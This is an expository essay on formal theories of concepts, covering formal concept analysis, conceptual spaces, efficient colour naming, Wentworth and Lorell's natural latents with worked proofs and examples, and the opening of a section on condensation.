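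One concept is more specific than another if its extent lies inside the other's or, equivalently, if its intent contains the other's. The robin's concept, for example, lies below both the fliers and the egg-layers. Under this ordering the concepts form a complete lattice, meaning that any group of them has a most specific concept above them all and a most general one below them all. According to *Representing partition lattices through FCA* (2020), Bernhard Ganter and Wille also proved the converse, that every complete lattice is the concept lattice of some table. The theory therefore allows any complete lattice as a hierarchy, and the table determines which one results.

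The nineteenth-century philosopher Hermann Lotze objected to the idea that people form concepts by abstraction, because one could abstract from cherries and raw meat to get *red juicy food*, which is not a sensible concept. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, replies that formal concept analysis avoids arbitrary concepts by requiring sets to be closed. This requirement rules out a category of just cherries and raw meat if the table also contains ripe tomatoes, but *red juicy food* is itself closed as long as the table has columns for red, juicy and edible.

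### Too many concepts

Suppose we add a cross to the table to show that the bat swims. Each animal now lacks exactly one attribute, a different one in each case, and all eight sets of animals are closed. *On the Size of ∃-Generalized Concepts* (2017) points out that the same pattern with n objects and n attributes has 2ⁿ concepts. The objects in any set share every attribute except the ones its members lack. Each object outside the set lacks one of these shared attributes, so no outside object has them all, and the set is closed. For example, the robin and the penguin now share only egg-laying, which the bat lacks.

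 With 20 objects there are 1,048,576 concepts, and every class of objects counts as one, as in the ugly duckling theorem.

Recording errors can have the same effect. If 20 objects all have the same 20 attributes, there is only one concept. Leaving out a single cross from the table makes it two, and each further omission in a new row and column doubles the number, so 20 such errors among the 400 entries produce more than a million concepts.

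One remedy is to score the concepts and keep the best. *On interestingness measures of formal concepts* (2016) compares such scores. A well-known one, *stability*, is the proportion of subsets of a concept's extent that have the same intent as the whole extent. In the original table, the fliers have a stability of one half, because two of the four subsets of {robin, bat} share flying and nothing else. The egg-layers have a stability of one quarter, so that concept depends more on which animals are in the table. In the damaged table of 20 objects, a concept with ten members has a stability of 1/1,024. Filtering by stability would therefore remove nearly all of the spurious concepts, but it could not restore the single concept that the errors destroyed.

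### Conceptual spaces

Attributes like *flies* are either present or absent, whereas weight, pitch and temperature come in degrees. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors calls these *quality dimensions*. In his theory of conceptual spaces, each thing is a point whose coordinates are its values on such dimensions, and the distance between two points measures how dissimilar the things are. Dimensions that belong together form a *domain*. The colour domain has three dimensions: saturation, brightness and hue, which runs in a circle.

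Gärdenfors proposed that a *natural property*, such as red or sweet, is a *convex* region of a single domain. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so if two shades are red, every shade between them is red. Full concepts such as *apple* combine properties from several domains (Bechberger and Kühnberger, 2018, *Formalized Conceptual Spaces with a Geometric Representation of Correlations*).

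The convexity rule excludes "grue". On a chart with hue on one axis and the time of first examination on the other, a green emerald examined early and a blue one examined late are both grue, but the line between them passes through blue-green stones, which are not grue. Grue speakers could redraw the hue axis so that "grue" is convex and "green" is not. Gärdenfors replies that the axes have to fit how people judge similarity. Researchers usually collect many similarity ratings and use a statistical method, such as multidimensional scaling, to place the items so that the distances between them match the ratings.

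Convexity also depends on how one measures distance. If distance is the sum of the differences along each dimension, as on a street grid, the only convex regions are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. *A Thorough Formalization of Conceptual Spaces* (2017) uses *child* and *adult* to show the problem with this. Children get taller as they get older, so *child* covers a slanting area on a chart of age and height, and no such box fits it. The paper instead requires only that a region contain everything between a central point and every other point in the region.

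### Prototypes and their cells

Prototypes can produce convex regions. If every point belongs to its nearest prototype, the space divides into *Voronoi cells*, which are always convex with ordinary straight-line distance.

To prove this, take two prototypes, p and q. A point x is at least as close to p as to q if

|x − p|² ≤ |x − q|².

Multiplying out gives |x|² − 2p·x + |p|² ≤ |x|² − 2q·x + |q|². The |x|² terms cancel, leaving

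2(q − p)·x ≤ |q|² − |p|².

The left side is linear in x, so the points that satisfy this condition are those on one side of a flat boundary halfway between p and q. If two points are on that side, so is the whole line segment between them. The cell of p is the set of points that satisfy the condition for every rival prototype, so it also contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

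A person who remembers only the prototypes can therefore reconstruct all the categories. But Douven and Gärdenfors (2020), in *What Are Natural Concepts?*, argue that neither convexity nor prototypes can explain which concepts are natural. Any flat cut through colour space leaves a convex region on each side, so countless arbitrary divisions also produce convex categories. And a prototype is the most typical member of a category, so identifying it requires already having the category.

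Douven and Gärdenfors instead treat the choice of concepts as an engineering problem. On their view, natural concepts are the cells of the best-designed partition of a similarity space. The partition has to suit a creature that has limited memory and imperfect senses but must act, learn quickly and communicate. Its concepts should be few enough to remember, informative enough to guide action, and learnable from a few examples. Their prototypes should represent them well and be easy to tell apart. These aims can conflict. A carpenter needs to distinguish several kinds of hammer, but for most people the extra concepts would be a burden.

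Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal had already turned part of this idea into a formula in 2007. Their score for a partition adds the similarity of every pair of things in the same category to the dissimilarity of every pair in different categories. Suppose two shades have a similarity of 0.9, and a third has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. Grouping the first two scores 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.5, while grouping the first and third scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.1. The best-scoring partitions of 330 colours into three, four, five and six categories closely resembled the colour vocabularies of many languages.

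One objection is that several partitions might be equally good. If colour space were perfectly round, rotating the best partition would not change its score. Douven and Gärdenfors reply that colour space as people perceive it is irregular, so some angles are better than others. They accept that some domains may have more than one best design, and they use designs that score almost equally well to explain why concepts differ between cultures. Their account is therefore more definite about colour than about concepts in general, and even for colour the researchers had to set the number of categories by hand.

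### Convex categories from signalling games

Jäger (2007), in *The evolution of convex categories*, argued that theorists need not assume convexity, because it can result from the evolution of communication. In his model, a sender sees a randomly chosen point in a space and sends one of a few words. A receiver hears the word and picks a point, and both players do better the closer the two points are. The sender does best to use the word whose point is nearest, whatever points the receiver associates with the words, and this divides the space into Voronoi cells.

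Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel (2009) also worked out the receiver's best strategy in *Voronoi Languages*. If the loss is the squared distance, the receiver should pick the average point of each cell. Suppose two words cover the points between 0 and 1, which are all equally likely, and the sender switches words at K. The receiver's best guesses are K/2 and (1 + K)/2, and the sender should switch halfway between them. Solving K = (K/2 + (1 + K)/2)/2 gives K = 1/2. Neither player can then do better by changing strategy alone.

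In two dimensions, a language can be stable, meaning that no small change improves it, without being the best one. Jäger and colleagues considered a rectangle that two words divide in half. Halving the long sides always gives the smaller loss, but halving the short sides is also stable if the rectangle is nearly square. For sides of 1 and 1.2, the worse language is stable even though it has about 24% more loss. Their simulations also show that languages make finer distinctions among common points than among rare ones.

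In these models, convex categories result from successful communication, with some exceptions. O'Connor cites Elliott Wagner's results in *Evolving Perceptual Categories* that non-convex categories can also persist, although this is less likely when there are many possible states. She also points out that similarity enters the models only through the payoffs. If the same escape route works against leopards and human hunters, monkeys may evolve a single category for both, however different they are. The categories are convex in a space where things are close together if the same actions work for them, and this need not match a space based on physical resemblance.

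*The Extreme Points of Fusions* (2024) also derives convex categories and prototypes without communication, for a single decision-maker who can acquire or process only limited information.

### Colour naming and the information bottleneck

Researchers have tested these ideas most thoroughly on colour. The main data come from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 unwritten languages, about 24 per language, named 330 coloured chips. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) uses the survey to test whether languages balance the precision of their colour words against the complexity of the colour vocabulary.

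They measured this balance with the *information bottleneck*, a principle that Naftali Tishby and two colleagues published in 1999. In the model, a speaker has a particular colour in mind, but only imprecisely, so her meaning M is a probability distribution spread over similar colours. She chooses a word W, and the listener uses it to infer the colour U. The best naming system q, which gives the probability of each word for each meaning, minimizes

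F[q] = I(M;W) − β I(W;U).

The first term is the system's *complexity*, the number of bits its words carry about the speaker's meaning. The second contains its *accuracy*, the number of bits they carry about the colour, and β sets the weight given to accuracy. A language with one word for everything has zero complexity and accuracy. Adding a distinction improves the system if it adds more than 1/β bits of accuracy per bit of complexity. A word can't carry more information about the colour than about the speaker's meaning, so when β is 1 or less, no system does better than one with a single word.

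Zaslavsky and colleagues found the value of β that best fitted each language and compared the language with the theoretical optimum. The best-fitting values averaged 1.03, and the languages fell short of the optimum by an average of only 0.18 bits. To test whether any reasonable system would do as well, they made 39 variants of each language by shifting all its categories around the hue circle. In 93% of cases, the real language did better than all its variants, and in the rest it did better than most of them.

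Like real languages, the model's best systems also have gradual boundaries and leave some colours without an agreed name, features that a division into sharp regions would miss. As β increases, new categories appear one after another, roughly in the order that Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed in 1969 for the development of colour vocabularies. The model's main failure is that it introduces yellow first, whereas the simplest languages in the survey have words for black, white and red but no major category for yellow.

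The results depend partly on how often people need to talk about each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated this from the naming data and tested the estimate on languages they had left out. When they assumed instead that all colours come up equally often, the average shortfall rose to 0.24 bits, and a measure of the difference between actual and predicted naming rose from 0.18 to 0.39. Naming is therefore still near-optimally efficient under the simpler assumption, but the model predicts the categories much less accurately.

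The study also averages each language's speakers into a single system, which may be one that no individual uses. *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* shows how much speakers of one language can differ. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, the average person named only 49% of 23 coloured tiles, and each tile received about eight different names across the group. Even so, 74% of the sets of tiles that a person gave the same name fell within a single category familiar from other languages.

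Later work suggests how efficient systems could arise. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks developed systems that balanced complexity and accuracy much as human languages do, but this depended on their communicating in discrete symbols. Efficient naming therefore doesn't seem to require human biology. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) obtained efficient, human-like systems by having artificial agents both communicate and pass their language on to new learners.

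Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *On convexity and efficiency in semantic systems*, asked whether convexity helps explain how languages categorise colours beyond what efficiency already explains. They generated 971,525 perfectly convex colour systems and found that many were highly inefficient. This shows that convexity does not guarantee efficiency, but not how often convex systems are inefficient, because the search targeted inaccurate ones. They also compared real systems with variants made by shifting the categories. Of the real systems, 93% were more efficient than all their variants, but only 13% were more convex than all of them. Since shifting a convex system usually leaves it nearly convex, convexity can't explain why languages have these categories rather than the shifted ones.

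Efficient categories need not be convex either. Imel and Zaslavsky give the example of two words, one meaning *straight* (forward or backward) and the other *turn* (left or right). On a circle of directions, each word covers two separate regions. But in their mathematical version, the speaker represents opposite directions identically, so Gärdenfors could reply that forward and backward are the same point in the speaker's similarity space. Northern Paiute, a language of the western United States, uses the same terms for grandparents and grandchildren, and he could similarly reply that both are two generations away. Such replies are weak, though, because almost any category becomes convex if one may choose the dimensions afterwards.

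### Where the attributes and dimensions come from

In both theories, whether a grouping is well formed depends on attributes or dimensions that someone must supply first. Adding a column for "grue" to a table makes the grue things a formal concept. In conceptual spaces, even the scale of a dimension matters. Suppose one mushroom prototype has a cap 2 cm wide and a stalk 2 cm tall, and another has a 6 cm cap and a 6 cm stalk. A mushroom with a 5 cm cap and a 2 cm stalk is closer to the first, at a distance of 3 against 4.1. If differences in the cap count three times as much, the distances become 9 and 5, and the mushroom changes category. Both scales divide the space into convex regions, so convexity can't determine which scale to use.

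Otsuka notes that the same problem held back early AI systems, because extracting the relevant attributes from human experts was slow and difficult. Similarity ratings avoid listing attributes, but they come from people who already have concepts, which may influence the ratings. Relying on these ratings is reasonable in a theory of adult human categories, but it can't explain how an agent gets its first concepts.

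Machine learning partly answers this, because a system can build its own dimensions. Otsuka's example is word2vec, a program that learns from text to represent words as points. If the vocabulary has 10,000 words, each word starts with its own dimension. Training compresses these into a few hundred dimensions in which words with similar meanings are close together. The new dimensions usually have no meaning that a person could name, so they explain similarity better than they explain individual attributes.

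*The Conceptual VAE* (2022) trains a variational autoencoder to learn dimensions that correspond to domains such as colour and shape. This type of neural network compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The network learned interpretable domains from pictures of coloured shapes, but its training data included the names of the concepts. The paper shows that a system can learn a conceptual space from examples when labels specify which distinctions to make.

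Signalling games suggest that the dimensions of a similarity space could come from the consequences of actions. An agent need not know in advance whether a mushroom's cap width matters more than its stalk height if it can learn how much weight to give each by eating the wrong mushrooms. The modeller then doesn't need a ready-made measure of similarity, but still has to specify the possible states, actions and payoffs. The agent also has to be able to detect a difference before it can learn that the difference matters.

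## Natural latents: concepts that can be translated between models

In their theory of natural latents, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell start with agents who make the same predictions and ask which latent variables those agents can be sure of translating into each other's terms. The theory doesn't need a list of attributes or a scale of similarity.

The theory grew out of Wentworth's earlier work on *information at a distance*, which he discusses in *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an interview on the podcast AXRP. Most details of an object don't affect things far away, because noise in between wipes them out. The motion of each molecule in a gear has no predictable effect on the other end of the machine, but the gear's speed does. Wentworth proposed that concepts are the short summaries that still matter at a distance. The theory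 of natural latents keeps the idea of a summary but replaces distance with two conditions on probabilities.

### The translation problem

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a model of the same environment. Both agents give the same probability to every combination of values of two observed variables, X1 and X2, but they may use different latents to explain them. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. She doesn't know which latent he uses, so the guarantee has to cover every latent he might have.

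The two thermometers from earlier, whose readings always agree, are a simple case. Suppose Alice's latent is the room temperature, which has two values, and Bob's has the four hidden states, two for each reading. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, because each of his states corresponds to one of her temperatures, but his is not a function of hers, because knowing that the room is warm leaves two of his states possible.

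Two conditions distinguish these latents. The first is *mediation*. A latent Λ mediates between X1 and X2 if they are independent once Λ is known:

P(x1, x2 | λ) = P(x1 | λ) × P(x2 | λ) for every value λ.

Once Λ is known, then, learning one variable gives no further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents are mediators, because model builders usually want latents to explain why the observed variables are related.

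The other condition is *redundancy*. A latent Λ is redundant if you can work it out from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. In symbols, Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. For example, if X1 and X2 are two small patches of a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant to the extent that each patch reveals it on its own. A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions.

| Latent for the two thermometers | Mediates | Redundant |
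|---|---|---|
| Room temperature, warm or cold | Yes | Yes |
| Bob's four hidden states | Yes | No |
| A constant | No | Yes |

Real variables rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the theory measures how far a latent is from meeting them, in bits. The mediation error is the KL divergence between the agent's distribution and one in which X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. For two variables, this equals I(X1;X2|Λ), the information one variable still gives about the other once Λ is known. The redundancy errors are H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2), the bits still needed to specify Λ once X1 or X2 is known.

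### Mediators determine redundant latents

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. To prove the exact version, let M be a mediator and R a redundant latent. Fix a value m of M, and let q be the probability, given m, that R has some value r. Either X1 or X2 alone is enough to compute R. Since X1 and X2 are independent given m, the conditional probability that the computation from X1 gives r while the one from X2 gives something else is q(1 − q). But the two computations always agree, so q(1 − q) must be zero, and q is either 0 or 1. This holds for every r, so the value of M determines the value of R.

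When the conditions hold only approximately, the errors add up:

H(R|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + H(R|X1) + H(R|X2).

Wentworth and Lorell prove their bound with diagrams, but the standard rules for entropy also give it in two steps. First, divide the uncertainty about R given M into the part that X1 would remove and the part that would remain:

H(R|M) = I(R;X1|M) + H(R|X1,M).

The remaining part is at most H(R|X1), because knowing M as well can't increase uncertainty. For the other part, note that X1 reveals at least as much about R and X2 together as about R alone, so

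I(R;X1|M) ≤ I(X1;X2|M) + I(R;X1|X2,M).

The last term is at most H(R|X2), since X1 can't remove more uncertainty about R than X2 leaves. Adding up the pieces gives the bound.

Suppose Alice's latent is natural. Every mediator determines it because it is redundant, so it is the smallest mediator, in the sense that any other contains at least as much information. It is also the largest redundant latent, because as a mediator it determines all the others. Two natural latents therefore determine each other and differ only in how they label their values. For example, Alice might call her values "warm" and "cold" where Bob has 1 and 0. If the latents are only approximately natural, translation may lose a few bits, but no more than the bound allows.

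This gives Alice her guarantee, since Bob's latent is a mediator. It also shows that only natural latents can provide that guarantee. Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, as in the earlier model where a wire makes one thermometer copy the other. X1 is a mediator because once it is known, X2 can reveal nothing more about X1. Alice's latent must then be a function of X1. Bob could also use X2, so her latent must be a function of X2 too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

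The converse relies on the assumption that Alice's latent mediates. Without it, she could choose a constant, which is a function of any latent Bob might use but explains none of the dependence between the observed variables.

Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why different agents might come to use natural latents without trying to. A system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel would benefit from using the smallest mediator, and one that has to cope with losing some of its inputs would benefit from tracking redundant information. They offer this as an intuition rather than a theorem, and whether it holds for trained networks is an empirical question.

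### Two thousand coin flips

Suppose Carol has a coin of unknown bias and thinks every probability of heads from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Let X1 and X2 be the two batches.

The bias is an exact mediator because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The majority of the first batch is approximately redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second nearly always has the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that, given the second batch, stating the majority of the first takes an average of 0.058 bits.

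We can check this figure roughly. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03. About 6% of possible biases are that close to one half, and for those the first batch's majority is still close to 50/50, with an entropy of about one bit. For other biases, the second batch almost determines the first batch's majority, so the entropy is near zero. The average is therefore about 0.06 bits.

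If both redundancy errors are at most 0.058 bits, the theorem implies that the bias determines the majority result to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Counting the errors separately halves this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own majority with no error. The actual value is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is fairly tight here.

Neither latent in this example is natural, though. The two batches share almost four bits of information, because the number of heads in one predicts the number in the other well. The majority result carries only about one of these bits, so it is a poor mediator. The bias mediates perfectly, but no batch of flips can determine it exactly. Carol could round the bias to make it easier to recover, but then each rounded value would cover a range of biases, and the batches would again share information that the latent left out.

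*Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* describes this trade-off exactly. Consider latents that are functions of the observed variables, and let S be the sum I(X1;Λ) + I(X2;Λ). With two variables, the errors are

- mediation: I(X1;X2) + H(Λ) − S;
- the two redundancy errors combined: 2H(Λ) − S.

For Carol's majority result, H(Λ) is 1 bit and S is about 1.94, which gives a mediation error of 2.9 bits and a redundancy error of 0.06. Among latents with the same entropy, the one with the largest S has the smallest mediation and redundancy errors. Someone looking for a natural latent can therefore choose an entropy and maximize S, which is probably easier than working with the two conditions directly. A latent with little entropy does worse on mediation because it can't carry all the shared information, while one with a lot does worse on redundancy because it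 contains details that a single variable doesn't reveal.

A natural latent exists when the smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent are the same. In the coin example, they differ greatly. Any mediator must carry at least the four bits that the batches share, but the only exactly redundant latent is a constant. This is because any number of heads in one batch can occur with any number in the other.

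### When a natural latent exists

Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether two players both roll three-sided dice numbered 1 to 3 or both roll three-sided dice numbered 4 to 6. Let X1 and X2 be their rolls. If the first player rolls a 2, the second must roll a 1, 2 or 3. Whether the dice are low or high is a natural latent because one can tell from either roll alone and, once it is known, the rolls are independent.

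The general condition has the same form. An exact natural latent exists if and only if some constraint between the two variables meets two requirements. Redundancy requires that f1(X1) = f2(X2) with certainty, which makes the constraint *deterministic*. Mediation requires that X1 and X2 be independent given this shared value. Linking each value of X1 to every value of X2 that can occur with it sorts the values into blocks. Values in the same block are linked directly or through a chain of others, so they must have the same value of the latent. The candidate latent is therefore the block's label, and it is an exact natural latent if X1 and X2 are independent within each block.

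The theory depends heavily on approximation because rare exceptions can eliminate an exact natural latent. If the second player picks up a die from the wrong set once in a thousand games, every value of X1 can occur with every value of X2. The two blocks then merge into one, whose label is a constant. This label doesn't explain why the rolls nearly always match, so no exact natural latent is left. But the set that the first player's die came from is still an exact mediator, and stating it takes only 0.011 bits once the second player's roll is known.

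Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example. In a sealed container of gas in equilibrium, X1 and X2 describe the positions and velocities of all the molecules in two separate regions. Each region contains so many molecules that either one gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and the estimates nearly always agree, so temperature is approximately redundant. It is also an approximate mediator, because chaotic motion scrambles the details between regions that are not too close together. Once the temperature is known, one region's molecules provide almost no further information about the other's. If Bob's model tracked every molecule, Alice could still recover the temperature from it.

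The two variables can also be the states of one system at different times. If a fly is in a house with all the doors shut, its position after an hour gives no information about where it started except which room it was in. Either position is enough to identify the room, and given the room, the two positions are independent. Wentworth and Lorell describe the general case as a system where part of the state stays fixed over some period while the rest mixes thoroughly. The fixed part is then an approximate natural latent between the starting and ending states.

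Some closely related variables have no natural latent. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin tosses, recorded as 0 or 1, and let X3 = X1 XOR X2, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. With three variables, a redundant latent must be a function of each one. Because X1 and X2 are independent, anything that can be computed from X1 alone and also from X2 alone must be a constant. A constant does not mediate between the three variables, because any two of them determine the third, so they have no natural latent.

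Allowing approximation doesn't help much. If each redundancy error is at most ε bits, applying the theorem with a constant as the mediator between X1 and X2 shows that the latent has at most 2ε bits of entropy. Such a small latent can account for very little of the one bit that ties the three variables together, so the mediation error is at least 1 − 4ε bits. At least one of the errors must therefore be a fifth of a bit or more. The variables here are connected by *synergy*, information that several variables carry jointly and none carries alone, and the redundancy condition excludes it.

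### Stochastic and deterministic latents

Wentworth and Lorell's original definition, in *Natural Latents: The Math*, had a weaker redundancy condition. It required only that I(Λ;X1|X2) and I(Λ;X2|X1) be small, so that once one variable is known, the other reveals almost nothing more about the latent, though the latent can remain uncertain. They call latents that meet this condition *stochastic* and those that meet the stronger condition *deterministic*.

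A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) illustrates the difference between stochastic and deterministic natural latents. Suppose the temperature affects both whether a bathroom mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. Once the temperature is known, the mirror gives no further information about the skin. Once the state of the mirror is known, the skin gives almost no further information about the temperature. But neither reveals the exact temperature, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent and not a deterministic one. The deterministic latent is whether the temperature is above or below some threshold. A reply to the comment pointed out that this works only if the mirror and the skin change at about the same temperature.

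Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, because one can look for three variables each of which mediates between the other two, but they support a weaker guarantee. In March 2025, Wentworth and Lorell guaranteed only that Alice could faithfully express her latent in terms of Bob's, whereas in the September version, they guaranteed that her latent is a function of his. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* had already shown that the stronger, deterministic definition gives minimality, maximality and uniqueness. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors not much larger, so that they could adopt the deterministic definition without losing any cases.

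This is easy to prove in the exact case. The variables must fall into blocks, as in the dice example, and a stochastic latent can only be the block label with some random noise added. Removing the noise leaves a deterministic latent. The approximate case took much longer to prove. Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof in April 2025, then announced their own in August.

In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell began their proof by *resampling* the latent, which means drawing a new value at random from the old latent's probability distribution given X2. The new latent depends on X2 alone, so one of its redundancy errors is zero. They argued that the other error would be at most nine times the original limit. They considered revealing the latent's value only with probability p and leaving it blank otherwise, which multiplies all the errors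 by p. They concluded that it was enough to prove the result for tiny errors, where they took KL divergence to behave like the square of an ordinary distance. The distance they needed was at most three short steps, which gives the factor of nine when squared.

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood spent about 20 hours working through the proof before they found that this step fails. KL divergence can be treated as a squared distance only when the ratio of the two probabilities is close to one. Suppose one distribution gives a value of the latent a probability of 1 in 10, and the other gives it 1 in 10,000. Blanking the latent 99.9% of the time makes both probabilities a thousand times smaller, but their ratio is still 1,000. With Lorell's help, Gillen and Harwood strengthened their counterexamples to show that resampling can increase the error by any factor, so replacing nine with a larger number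 would not fix the step.

In October 2025, Lorell proved that resampling works if error is measured by the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, the mean of the KL divergences of two distributions from their average. A probability is never more than twice its average with another, so extreme ratios have less effect on the error. The square root of the divergence also behaves like a distance, so the distance between two distributions is at most the sum of the steps between them. Lorell showed that each of the new latent's errors is at most five times the sum of the old errors. But this repaired only one step of the argument. The theory's other proofs rely on the way KL divergences add up, so Wentworth and Lorell could not just change measures throughout.

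Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen searched for counterexamples to the conjecture itself and found none. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (January 2026), they compared the best stochastic and deterministic latents for many pairs of variables. When both variables had two values, the deterministic latent's total error was at most about 1.82 times the stochastic one's. When both had three values, the largest reliable ratios were around 1.79, but that search was harder and could have missed worse cases.

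They also tried to prove the conjecture with the simplest deterministic latents, but this can't work in general. A constant always has a total error of I(X1;X2), and a copy of X1 always has a total error of H(X1|X2). The conjecture would follow if no stochastic latent had a much smaller error than the best of these. But suppose two strings have the same first k bits and unrelated last k bits. The shared bits are an exact natural latent, while a constant or a copy of either string has an error of k bits.

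Lorell has since settled the question with a proof published in August 2026, after about a month of work with language models. A later note in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* points to the proof, which is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic latent. Others soon reduced this factor to 96 and found a case that requires a factor of at least 1.948, which is higher than any in Harwood and Gillen's searches. Another Lean proof extends the result to more than two variables, with a factor that depends on how many there are.

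The size of the factor matters in practice. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 means the deterministic latent's error could be as high as 1.8 bits, which for many variables is no better than using a constant. A factor of 96 lowers that limit to about 0.1 bits, and a factor of two would make the difference between the definitions unimportant.

The theorem also bounds only the total error. A version that required the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one would be false. Let X1 be a fair coin toss and X2 a copy that is wrong one time in ten, so that they share 0.531 bits. A stochastic latent can mix a copy of X1 with a constant by revealing X1 one time in a hundred and otherwise staying blank. Its mediation error is 0.526 bits and its redundancy error is 0.005. No deterministic latent can mix the two in this way. A constant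 has a mediation error of 0.531, which is slightly too much, and every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.469, about a hundred times that of the stochastic latent.

### What the guarantee assumes

Alice's guarantee requires that she and Bob agree exactly on their predictions about X1 and X2. They may disagree about everything else, so the assumption is more reasonable than it first sounds. But the theorem allows only for small errors in mediation and redundancy, and small disagreements in prediction can matter too. Suppose X1 and X2 are two copies of a file of ten million random bits. Alice is certain that the copies match, and uses the contents as her latent. Bob thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the files are unrelated. His latent is the shared contents if the files match, and just the word "unrelated" if they don't.

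The KL divergence from Alice's predictions to Bob's is less than two millionths of a bit. Yet in Bob's model, his latent leaves an average of ten bits of uncertainty about hers, because he has no record of ten million bits in the rare case. The translation would still succeed 999,999 times in a million, so the problem is partly that failure is measured in average bits. Wentworth has acknowledged that the theorems are not robust in this respect, and points to a version based on program lengths that is robust.

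The theory also doesn't solve the problem of "grue", because the theorem assumes that the agents make the same predictions, and so have already settled which regularities to expect. Let X1 be the colours of emeralds that people examine before the critical date and X2 the colours of those they examine later. Someone who expects all emeralds to be green and someone who expects them all to be grue make different predictions about X2, so the theorem does not apply to them.

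The agents must also agree on how to divide what they observe into variables. Suppose a bird has an even chance of being white, of being ringed and of singing, all independently. If X1 records whether the bird is white and whether it is ringed, and X2 records whether it is white and whether it sings, the natural latent is whiteness. If X2 instead records whether the bird sings and whether it has the artificial feature *white if and only if ringed*, the two variables together still reveal the same three facts. But the natural latent is now the artificial feature, because that is what can be worked out from either variable alone.

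On the other hand, the natural latent doesn't depend on how an agent describes the information within each variable. It would stay the same if X1 recorded whiteness and the artificial feature instead of whiteness and the ring, because the conditions depend only on probabilities. This is progress on the ugly duckling problem, where changing the list of features was enough to change which birds were alike. The only arbitrary choice left is what information goes into which variable. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the variables as separate in space or time, which rules out many strange divisions, though the choice may still reflect an agent's purposes.

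The theorem also assumes that Bob's latent accounts for everything that connects X1 and X2. If he has noticed only part of the connection, or models some of it as a direct link between the variables, his latent need not contain Alice's. Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists. For example, if Bob's latent is a complete record of X1, Alice's concept is some function of that record, but the theorem gives no method for finding the function or computing it quickly. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

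The error bounds also get worse as the number of variables grows. Suppose a die of unknown bias is rolled 1,000 times. A single roll reveals very little about the bias, so the bias is not redundant over individual rolls. Any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate, which suggests requiring only that one can work out the latent from all the variables but one. But the proven bounds for this weaker condition are poor when there are so many variables. Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one variable and the last 500 as another. This should give much better bounds, although the coin example shows that such a latent still has to trade precision against redundancy.

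Sometimes there is no obvious way to group the variables. A single atom's state is compatible with being part of a dog, a cat or an elephant, so *dog* is not redundant over atoms. A weaker condition requires only that the dog be recognizable with any single atom missing. This is too weak, since people can recognize a dog from far less. It also admits latents that summarize nothing, such as a complete list of the three bits in the XOR example, where any two bits determine the third. Large pieces of the animal may each be enough to identify it, but someone has to choose the pieces. Condensation, a related theory, instead allows a latent to be relevant to some variables and not others.

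## Condensation: concepts as an efficient filing of information

One can work out a natural latent from any of the variables it explains, but most of what an agent knows is relevant to only some questions. Knowing fluid mechanics helps with questions about pipes and rivers but not with questions about French history. *Condensation*, a theory of concepts that Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, allows for this. An agent condenses its information by dividing it among many latent variables, each relevant to particular questions, so that it can answer any set of questions by reading little more information than the answers contain.

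### The reference desk

Demski's (2025) review *Condensation* explains the theory using the analogy of a reference desk. Visitors bring questions from a known list, and clerks answer them using notebooks, each tagged with the questions it is relevant to. A visitor asks all her questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of them. Efficiency depends only on the amount of text in the fetched notebooks, not on shelf space or how much thinking the clerk does.

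Suppose one notebook covers fluid mechanics and another covers population dynamics, and both need an explanation of differential equations. If each notebook has its own copy, a clerk answering a question about both subjects reads the explanation twice. Moving it to a third notebook tagged with both subjects avoids this. Combining everything in one notebook would too, but it would make the clerk read about fluids to answer a question about populations. The most efficient arrangement keeps each piece of information in one place and tags it with exactly the questions that need it.

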